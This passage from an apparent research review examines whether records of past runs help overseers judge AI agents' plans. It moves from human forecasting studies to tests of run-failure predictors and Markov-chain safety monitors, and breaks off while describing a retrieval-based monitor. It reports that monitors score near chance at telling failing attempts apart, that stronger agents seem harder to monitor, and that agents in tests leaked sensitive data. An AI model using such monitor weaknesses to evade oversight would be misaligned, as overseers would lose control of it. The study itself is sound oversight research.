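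Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a more systematic procedure for predicting the decisions that parties made in eight conflicts. Experts listed as many similar situations as they could, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each situation's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers. Experts without the procedure were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts made with it were right 46% of the time.

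Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. But experts were not randomly assigned to that group. They may already have known more about the conflicts, or the conflicts that brought several analogies to mind may have been easier to predict. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

Role-play, in which people acted out the parties' interaction, was a strong alternative to analogies, and its forecasts were right 62% of the time in Green's related research. Role-play works through the particular conflict, so it has more in common with a merits review than analogies do. An overseer might get a similar benefit from running the agent's plan in a test environment.

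Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, report two tests in business. For private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies performed better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. For film revenues, they introduced "similarity-based forecasting", which combines reference classes with case-based decision making and produced better forecasts than regression models. The film result is encouraging for a design that weights past runs by similarity, although every released film has revenue to forecast, while an overseer is usually estimating the chance of an uncommon event.

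McKinsey Quarterly describes a private-equity group that built up a forecast for an investment step by step and expected a return of about 50%. When the group filled in a table of similar investments, it found that this was more than double their average return. The article calls the outside-view forecast, based on similar investments, more accurate, but the investment was still in progress and the article gives no final return. The comparison gave the group reason to re-examine its forecast, but it doesn't establish which forecast was more accurate.

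### Training in a forecasting tournament

The largest experiment took place in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or to less than an hour of training. The training covered comparison classes and base rates, along with other advice such as averaging independent evidence and watching for common biases. Participants then forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a given date. Between 213 and 399 people a year made enough forecasts for the researchers to analyse.

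The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. In the version they used, someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

| | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
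| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These gains are useful for an hour's work, but they are hard to attribute to the outside view. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions, identify causes and consider best and worst cases, which is much closer to a merits review. This group improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about base rates.

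More direct evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle behind a forecast. Forecasts with the 580 explanations that cited comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those where trained forecasters gave an explanation but ticked no box. Of the ten principles, this one had the strongest link with accuracy. But forecasters chose when to tick it, and they may have done so mainly where a good comparison class existed. This may explain part of its good score. Circumstances also seem to have affected the worst score, 1.04 for "post-mortem analysis", which Chang and colleagues attribute to people writing post-mortems after bad forecasts.

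Researchers dispute the effect of training. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, reanalysed the first two years with a model that separates forecasting ability from how people chose and answered questions. In their best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank, largely disappeared or reversed. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, defends the original result, arguing that accurate forecasters need to be skilled at choosing questions and timing forecasts. Mellers proposes a joint tournament in which everyone answers the same questions over the same period.

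That tournament would be the more relevant test for overseers, who have to judge whatever plan arrives before it is carried out. They can't skip a difficult question or wait until the answer is almost known, as a forecaster can.

### Forecasts of project costs

*Reference class forecasting* is a fixed procedure for taking the outside view. A planner collects comparable finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adds enough to the new estimate to give a chosen chance of staying within budget. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first practical use, a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

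The line's business case put the cost at £320 million, including a £64 million reserve for overruns. The reviewers used the record of comparable projects to calculate that the line would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. A tram line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The scheme had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but the reviewers' correction was evidently in the right direction and far too small.

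The reviewers had expected their figures to be too low, because the guidelines were based on cost growth after the decision to build, and the tram project had not yet reached that decision. An overseer would make a similar mistake by judging an agent's first sketch of a plan by runs where a human had already approved the final version. One overrun can't refute the method, though, because a fifth of projects should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough.

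Later studies disagree about how accurate reference class forecasting is. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used data from real projects to compare it with common alternatives. These included Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a project many times with randomly varied costs and durations, and earned value management, which projects the final result from progress so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate for very large public projects. The largest projects may have too few close comparisons. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in their review *Reference class forecasting*, still list the method's validity and limits as open questions.

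### Formulas, experts and broken legs

An overseer who has both a base rate and a merits review must decide whether a person or a formula should combine them. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In a typical study, an expert and a formula fitted to past cases each predict something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or response to treatment. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%. In the rest they were about equal.

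These formulas usually include many facts about the individual case, so they are not pure outside views, and the finding is little evidence about whether to ignore a plan's details. It does favour combining the details and the record of past runs by a fixed rule, as SENTRY does, over leaving a reviewer to weigh them by judgment.

Meehl also raised the best-known objection. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should override the formula, even if it doesn't account for broken legs. In the online shop's case, if an engineer discovers that the billing job reads the column the agent wants to drop, the overseer should refuse the plan even if 500 similar drops went well.

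People too often treat a case as an exception to a formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed studies in which clinicians received a formula's conclusion and could depart from it. The clinicians generally did worse than if they had always followed the formula, because more of their departures were wrong than right. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found a similar pattern at 15 firms that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner.

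Frequent overrides of an accurate rule are hard to justify. Suppose a rule is right about 90 of 100 plans, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its decisions. The reviewer matches the rule's accuracy only if 10 of those reversals are correct, which means catching every mistake the rule made. A reviewer who reverses only four decisions improves on it if three of the reversals are correct.

This treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they often aren't. If a needless refusal wastes an hour and a bad approval destroys a database, a reviewer can be wrong in most refusals and still be worth having. So an organisation could let reviewers stop a plan on a plausible suspicion, but require them to cite a verifiable fact before approving one that past runs suggest is dangerous.

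A reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for knowing how similar runs ended. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that when experts forecast conflicts, their 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and their 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate. With so few forecasts, the gap could be chance, but the experts showed no sign of knowing when they were right.

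### Clinicians who saw similar cases

The closest parallel to showing a reviewer past runs comes from experiments in medical imaging. Choe and colleagues (2022), in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis with Chest CT*, asked eight readers to diagnose 80 patients who each had one of four lung diseases. The readers first judged the scans without help. Two weeks later they judged them again alongside the three most similar scans in a database, each labelled with its confirmed diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 61%, and they agreed with one another more often.

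That is a large gain, but no comparison group read the scans a second time without the similar cases, so familiarity with the scans may explain some of it. Specialists had confirmed the diagnoses in the retrieved cases, while the outcomes in an agent log are often not as well confirmed. The database also contained only the four diseases in the test, whereas a search of an agent log can return runs that have nothing useful in common with the plan, and a reviewer has to recognise when that has happened.

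Similar cases may not be the most helpful way to present the evidence. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) gave clinicians different kinds of support from an AI system. A list of probabilities for the possible diagnoses helped them more than a set of similar images did. Those probabilities came from an image classifier and were not base rates. Still, the result suggests testing whether overseers do better with "3 rollbacks in 40 similar runs" than with three logs to read.

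### The dispute over the term

Everything described so far could be called the "outside view", and some critics think the term is too broad. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, argues that the term once meant reference class forecasting but now covers many other methods. People use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, or distrusting a conclusion because it sounds strange. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method, because evidence for one of these methods is not evidence for the rest.

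The studies above include an expert who recalls two analogies, a formula with dozens of inputs and a table of cost overruns, which have little in common except that they all use past cases. Even specialists find it hard to say what counts as an outside view. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a UK government document, says Monte Carlo simulation can count as a "semi outside view", since it uses historical data but still depends on the project manager's assumptions.

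The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has a different complaint, that people can use the term "outside view" to dismiss relevant differences. In a mock dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato argues that life and death must generate each other, as sleeping and waking do. When the other speaker objects that the two cases are different, Plato replies that research has shown the outside view predicts better, and treats the objection as a way of avoiding an obvious generalisation. An overseer dismisses a relevant difference in the same way if an engineer names the report that a column drop will break and the overseer answers that most column drops are fine.

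In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises people whose project is broadly similar to earlier ones to ask how long those took and to ignore what seems special about their own. He objects to using this method where the similarity is itself in doubt. Chang and colleagues would apply it more widely, because comparison classes were associated with better forecasts even for political events that some sceptics consider unique.

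Defenders can also point out that people can end an argument just as easily by saying "this case is different". In the planning experiments, students who finished late named causes that were more temporary and more specific to the assignment than the causes named by students who finished on time. If each failure gets its own explanation, no record of failures will ever count against a new plan.

The two sides can often settle the matter by checking an agent log. If a reviewer says that a fresh backup makes this drop safe, the overseer can check whether past drops with a fresh backup ended better. The two sides may then disagree about which runs to count, and the log may hold too few runs to decide the matter. But both still have to name the feature they think matters and the outcome they expect, which is roughly what Kokotajlo asks for.

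### From human forecasters to overseers of agents

The people in these experiments judged assignments, conflicts, investments, construction projects, patients and scans, but none reviewed an AI agent's plan. This difference matters most for whether an overseer is likely to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Researchers developed the outside view largely to correct people's optimism about their own plans, whereas an overseer judges somebody else's. Buehler's observers were too pessimistic before they saw any record, and an overseer may be too. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* traces excessive caution to considering risks one at a time, which makes each look worse than it would as part of a large set. Base rates might help an overly pessimistic overseer mainly by reducing needless refusals. Automated reviewers may err in the other direction, as later evidence on their overconfidence suggests.

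The outcomes also differ, because every assignment has a finishing time and every project has a cost, whereas most agent runs end without harm. Better forecasts of delays or better diagnoses among four diseases are weak evidence that people will use a 1% risk sensibly.

An agent log has a clear advantage over most of these experiments because it can supply every similar run, including the dull ones nobody would remember, whereas the students and the conflict experts relied on memory. But the students who recalled their past then ignored it, so simply adding a number to the approval screen may not be enough. The organisation could instead have reviewers write down the risk that the record implies, and then give a specific reason for any departure from it. It could later compare those reasons with what happened, at least for the plans it allowed.

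An organisation could also use the design of the experiment with observers to run a direct test. It could take logged plans with known outcomes and randomly assign reviewers to see the plan, the outcomes of similar runs, or both. It would need to include enough harmful runs to measure how often reviewers detect them, and to count the good plans reviewers refused as well as the bad ones they allowed.

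## Studies that predict an agent run's outcome from logged runs

Testing a predictor on logged runs takes fewer resources than running an experiment with reviewers. Researchers can give the predictor only the evidence that existed at some earlier point in a run, then compare its forecast with the recorded outcome. In most of these studies, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will complete its task, because that is easier to label than harm. However, an agent can fail harmlessly or complete its task while damaging something else.

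### How well models judge runs without a record

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured merits review on its own. They gave agents running three different models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. A reviewer running the same model as the agent then read the finished code change, or patch, and estimated the chance that it was correct. The reviewer could explore the code but could not run it.

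| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These automated reviewers were far too optimistic, unlike the human observers in the planning experiments, who were too pessimistic about other people's work. The reviewers were also barely better than chance at ranking good patches above bad ones. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the exact gaps may be out of date.

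The researchers then told the reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which lowered the estimates and improved calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the *expected calibration error* fell from 0.42 to 0.30. To compute this error, researchers group similar estimates, measure the gap in each group between the average estimate and the share of runs that succeeded, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

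Rescaling the original estimates with *Platt scaling* worked much better, with an error of 0.01. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts each raw estimate into the success rate that such estimates have had. If patches that a reviewer rated at 90% have succeeded 40% of the time, and patches rated at 60% have succeeded 30% of the time, the overseer replaces 90% with 40% and 60% with 30%. The new estimates match past success rates, but the patches stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. An overseer could get almost perfect calibration by giving every GPT-5.2-Codex patch a 35% chance of success, but that would not help in choosing which patches to check.

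Platt scaling is a simple way to combine the model's judgment of a patch on its merits with the record of past outcomes, which shows how much to trust that judgment. The effect resembles Kahneman and Tversky's correction. If past estimates hardly predicted outcomes, the fitted curve is nearly flat and moves every new estimate close to the base rate.

Seeing more of the attempt did not clearly help the reviewers. When they saw only the task and the existing code, their AUROCs were 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, slightly higher than with the finished patch. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Models that checked a run while it was under way became less confident as it went on, with little justification. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that went on to succeed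 than in runs that failed.

A reviewer that does equally well with or without seeing the attempt may be judging how hard the task is. Kaddour and colleagues could not check this, because each model attempted each task only once.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Repeated attempts make it possible to tell a hard task from a bad attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first task in nine attempts and the second in only one. Without looking at the runs, a predictor could give every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk.

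The ten failed runs and ten successful runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success:

- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair, the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so it ranks them wrongly.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score. Each tie counts as half.

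The overall AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within each task it is exactly 0.5, because the predictor has no information about which attempt will fail.

The same split works for any set of runs. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent attempting the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC for all other pairs

In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts at each, it was about 0.07%. With so few same-task pairs, going from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks would raise a predictor's pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if nothing else changed. The pooled score is therefore almost no evidence of whether a monitor can recognise a failing attempt.

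The researchers applied this split to about 164,000 logged runs, most of them coding tasks. They compared ordinary predictors with a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same agent failed in its other attempts at the same task. These are the results for 80,036 runs by three Llama models:

| Evidence used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
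| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate in other attempts | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The oracle has a much higher pooled score than any predictor that reads the run, although it can't distinguish between attempts. Predictors that read the run slowly gain some ability to distinguish them. In a second coding dataset, from a stronger model, the within-task score was still about 0.50 after 20 turns.

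More sophisticated methods also scored close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5) early in a run. The researchers rebuilt a published monitor that summarises a run as a sequence of activities. Their version reproduced the published pooled score of about 0.80, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Predictions of failure from the internal activity of two models averaged 0.509 and 0.513. Overall, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. A small signal could still exist, since the test of one model's internal activity could only rule out scores of about 0.554 or more.

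Some earlier scores may also be too high because the tests leaked information about a run's final length. Researchers often test a monitor at a set fraction of a run, such as 25%, but an overseer doesn't know how long a run will last. The rebuilt monitor scored 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that showed it a similar amount of the run. The run's final length scored 0.614 on its own.

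Stronger agents may be harder to monitor in this way. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest, which is no better than guessing. The models differ in more than ability, so this is only an association. But if it holds, a monitor that works on current agents may not work as well on later, stronger ones.

The same 17 models provide a rare test of combining a record with the present run:

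| Evidence used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other attempts at the same task | 0.894 | 0.103 |
| The present run, read to its end | 0.726 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 |

Using the record and the present run together gave a slightly better ranking than using the record alone, and the same Brier score. It did much better on both measures than using the present run alone. This supports the outside view, but the test conditions favoured it. The record contained earlier attempts at exactly the same task by the same agent, which few overseers will have. The evidence from the present run was limited to simple statistics such as message lengths, error counts and word frequencies, and no model reviewed the agent's reasoning or judged its plan.

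### Where to spend scrutiny

The researchers also tested whether acting on these predictions would help an agent solve more tasks. They replayed logged runs under a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for) and counted the tasks solved. One policy used results from another model to choose which tasks to attempt first. Another went through the tasks one after another and stopped a run after five turns if the rebuilt monitor gave it a low chance of success.

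On 250 tasks, the policy of choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 more than the policy of stopping runs, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be due to chance.

They then simulated monitors of known accuracy to find out how accurate one would have to be. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. In the second coding dataset, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million. Monitors need to be this accurate because stopping a run that would have succeeded loses a solved task, while stopping one that would have failed saves only the tokens it would still have used.

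These thresholds apply to saving compute. The threshold for preventing harm could be lower, because an overseer who pauses a run to consult an engineer only delays it, and a missed harm can be far worse than wasted tokens. Even so, an AUROC of 0.55 is too close to guessing to give an overseer much to act on.

A task's record is therefore mainly useful to an overseer for deciding what to scrutinize. Based on the record, the online shop could have an engineer read every change to the live database. But if an agent attempts the same change twice and one attempt is going wrong, the risk estimate from the record is the same for both, so someone has to examine the attempts themselves.

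This limit matters less before a run starts, when there is no attempt to examine and the kind of task is much of the available evidence. Outcomes are harder to predict for a new kind of task. When the researchers predicted failure from the text of a coding problem and its project, without any record of that task, the pooled AUROC was only about 0.60.

### Predictors trained on past outcomes

Another approach is to train the agent itself to forecast how its run will end, so that past outcomes shape the model and nobody has to retrieve them. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in text-based environments. After each action, the agent stated its confidence that it would eventually complete the task. The reward for the forecast was

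1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Honesty pays best under this rule. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time earns an average of 0.84 by stating 20%, 0.75 by stating 50% and 0.35 by stating 90%.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household, four versions of this training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of the reduction came from learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The training also improved the ranking, raising the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

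Hathidara does control for task difficulty, by comparing attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the trained agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but it was not significantly better than the untrained agent at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over the whole run. Some early warning about individual attempts therefore seems possible, at least for a weak agent in a simple environment.

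The position of a step in the run can also inflate a score, because failing agents often run longer. When Hathidara trained on recorded runs, the AUROC in ALFWorld rose to 0.68, but a predictor that used only the step number and the agent's output length reached 0.79. Any monitor that scores runs in progress should have to beat this kind of baseline.

A separate statistical model can predict a run's outcome without retraining the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which uses the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. HTC turns these probabilities into 48 measures, such as the model's confidence in its last step and how much its confidence varied. A simple statistical model then learns from a few hundred labelled runs how the measures relate to success.

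On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, HTC had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.45 and 0.59 for the agent's own stated confidence. But Zhang and colleagues do not control for task difficulty. Each AUROC compares runs on different questions, and the measures HTC uses include the number of steps, which the researchers describe as a stand-in for task complexity. HTC's predictions may therefore reflect how hard the question was, how badly the attempt went, or both.

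Their tests on new kinds of task are more informative for an overseer who must choose a reference class. A predictor trained on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranked runs on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam did, with an AUROC of about 0.64 in both cases. But its calibration error was 0.50, compared with 0.03 for the predictor trained on the harder exam, probably because agents succeed far less often on that exam. An overseer who uses past runs from easier work could likewise get a sensible ranking with probabilities that are badly wrong.

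Training on a mix of sources reduced this problem. A version of HTC trained on seven other sets of questions had a slightly lower calibration error on GAIA, a test of general assistants, than one trained on GAIA itself (0.12 compared with 0.14), but its ranking was slightly worse (0.65 compared with 0.69).

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested HTC on unfinished runs by web-browsing agents. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across four models and two sets of tasks. They put all runs of a given task in either the training data or the test data, so that a predictor couldn't rely on memorising how often a particular task fails. This only partly controls for task difficulty, because a predictor can still learn what hard tasks look like and AUROC is still calculated across different tasks.

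Pan and colleagues' main contribution is a way to label the steps of failed runs. If a run fails at step 30, marking all 30 steps as "failed" trains a predictor to treat sensible early steps as bad. They instead had a language model find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the steps from there on as failing. On 150 runs that people also labelled, the model placed the error within one step of the human choice 80% of the time. However, later steps are more likely to be labelled as failing, so a predictor might score well partly by tracking how long the run has lasted. The practical lesson for an organisation building a log is to record where a run went wrong as well as how it ended.

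In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) aimed instead to make it cheaper to test new agents on standard sets of tasks. They trained two predictors, one for success and one for failure, on more than 21,000 runs by other agents. When either predictor's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. This saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct.

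The test kept the new agent's runs out of the training data but included other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so the predictors could learn which tasks most agents fail. That is acceptable for ranking agents on a fixed set of tasks, but it means the test doesn't show that the system can recognise a failing attempt. On its second coding dataset, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* reports that EarlyEval's pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, while its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. At the end of the run, the pooled score was as high as 0.77, but the within-task score was still below 0.58.

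EarlyEval was also better at predicting failure than success. On Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require many different tools, 97% of its failure predictions were right at the recommended setting, but its confidence was never high enough to predict a success. An overseer deciding whether to let an agent continue without review needs evidence that the run is going well, and EarlyEval rarely provided it outside one set of coding tasks.

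### Forecasting safety violations from one step to the next

An overseer can also use a log to forecast harm if the log records how agents move between safe and unsafe situations. The usual tool is an *absorbing Markov chain*, a model in which a run moves between a small number of states until it reaches one it cannot leave.

The method starts with choosing a set of states and writing rules that assign each logged step to one of them. For example, the states might be "working", "has read sensitive data", "violation" and "done". The last two are absorbing, because the run ends there.

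Second, count the moves between states in past runs. If agents left "working" 1,000 times and went to "has read" on 200 of those occasions, the probability of that move is 0.2. Suppose the counts give these probabilities:

| From | To "working" | To "has read" | To "violation" | To "done" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Has read | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The third step is to calculate the chance that a run will ever reach a violation, where w is the chance for an agent that is working and r is the chance for one that has read sensitive data. A working agent can reach a violation only by reading sensitive data first, so w = 0.2r. An agent that has read the data can commit a violation immediately or return to work, where its chance is w again, so r = 0.1 + 0.5w. Substituting the first equation into the second gives r = 0.1 + 0.1r, so r = 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%,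 and w is 2.2%.

With more states, software solves all the equations at once. It puts the probabilities of moving between non-absorbing states in a matrix Q and calculates N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the average number of visits to one state by a run that starts in another or the same state. Here, a run that starts in "working" visits "has read" 0.22 times on average. Each visit has a 0.1 chance of leading to a violation, so the probability of a violation is again 0.22 × 0.1 = 2.2%.

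Finally, the overseer chooses a threshold for action. With a threshold of 5%, the overseer would let the agent start and pause it once the agent had read the data. The overseer can also predict only the next few steps. After the read, the chance of a violation is 10% within one step and 11% within three.

This method takes an outside view, with the state as the reference class. Its main weakness is that it treats all past visits to a state as similar, whatever led up to them. In the example, an agent that reads the data and returns to work gets the same 2.2% risk as before the read. The overseer could fix this by adding a state for "working after a read", but every extra state leaves fewer past moves for estimating each probability.

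*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. Experts write yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The researchers estimated a chain for each task from 30 runs. They added one to the count of every transition the experts considered possible, so that unseen transitions would not get a probability of zero. When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, the system stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

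| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest rule removed 94% of the unsafe runs, but also 82% of the completed tasks. A 50% threshold removed 47% and 31%, respectively. Treating such percentages as detection and false positive rates gives an AUROC of roughly 0.63, so the system was only moderately good at telling unsafe runs from harmless ones. Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it. Even an imprecise forecast can be useful when the response to it has little downside and the agent can correct itself.

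Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator, on software that does not use a language model. At the lowest threshold, 30%, it raised no false alarms in the safe test drives and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead. Some warnings came too late to help, including one 0.01 seconds before the violation. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe scenario, so it is weak evidence that the method can predict violations.

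Thirty runs per task are also too few to guarantee accurate risk estimates. The researchers calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for 95% confidence that the estimates are within ten percentage points of the truth. A weaker guarantee would need between 185 and 1,016 runs. Neither guarantee covers errors caused by the experts choosing the wrong states.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applied a similar method to office and technical work. Claude Sonnet carried out 40 simulated tasks several times each, producing 357 runs. The system tracks how sensitive the data the agent has read is, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The first two values never decrease during a run, so if the agent reads a password, that still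 counts in later assessments.

They report that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This is because their chain has no "done" state. If we remove "done" from the example above and rescale the other probabilities, "working" always leads to "has read", which leads to a violation one time in six. Every run that goes on long enough then ends in a violation. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the researchers use the risk over the next few steps.

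The risk of a violation within five steps depended heavily on the kind of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% risk. In system administration and debugging, the risk was below 5% at every level. A single chain for all tasks misleadingly showed a higher risk at "mild" (46%) than at "critical" (30%), partly because "mild" steps came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were common. Using a separate chain for each kind of task fixed this problem.

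On 72 test runs, the monitor with separate chains flagged 36 of the 38 runs with violations and 4 of the 34 safe ones. Its correct flags came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe runs. Letting it see the three most recent actions raised those figures to 58% and 47%.

This looks like a clear win for the record over merits review, but task type explains most of it:

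| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

Flagging every run in the first two groups, without examining any of them, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) across all 357 runs and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). On the test runs, the monitor caught 95% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs. The chain may still help by indicating when a violation is close, but these data give little evidence that it can predict which runs of a given kind will contain a violation.

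The definition of a violation also favours the monitor. Under the rules, a run is a violation if the agent reads sensitive data and then takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email, whatever the email contains. An agent that removes all the private details before sending a summary still counts as a violator. The monitor builds its forecasts from these same rules, while the language model had to judge violations without them. Some of the model's apparent misses may have been reasonable judgments that an email was harmless.

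A stronger test would have people judge which emails disclosed private information. It would also report results for data handling alone, where 80 runs had violations and 20 did not, because a monitor can't score well there just by recognising the kind of task.

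## Tests of monitors that retrieve past cases

The language model that did worse than SAFETYDRIFT's Markov chain had to decide what counted as a violation without seeing the rules. An organisation can avoid that problem by showing a monitor how people judged similar runs, and several teams have built monitors that use such precedents. Almost all the evidence comes from monitors that judge finished runs, and the stored labels are mostly verdicts. The evidence is therefore about whether precedents help a monitor judge a run, rather than whether base rates help it predict how a run will end.

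### How AgentAuditor works

AgentAuditor has the most detailed published tests. In the design by Luo and colleagues, one language model does all the reading and writing, and ordinary software does the searching:

1. *Tag the records.* The model describes each record's scenario, type of risk and behaviour in a few words, such as "code generation", "operational hazard" and "generated code without rate limiting".
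2. *Embed them.* An embedding model turns the full record and each of its three tags into lists of 512 numbers.
3. *Group them.* A clustering algorithm called FINCH links each record to its nearest neighbour, then merges the linked groups into larger ones. This produces several possible groupings, and the software picks the one in which the number of groups is closest to a tenth of the number of records.
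4. *Explain one case per group.* The software takes the record nearest the centre of each group. The model receives that record with its human label, "safe" or "unsafe", and writes a rationale for the label. The prompt tells the model not to question it.
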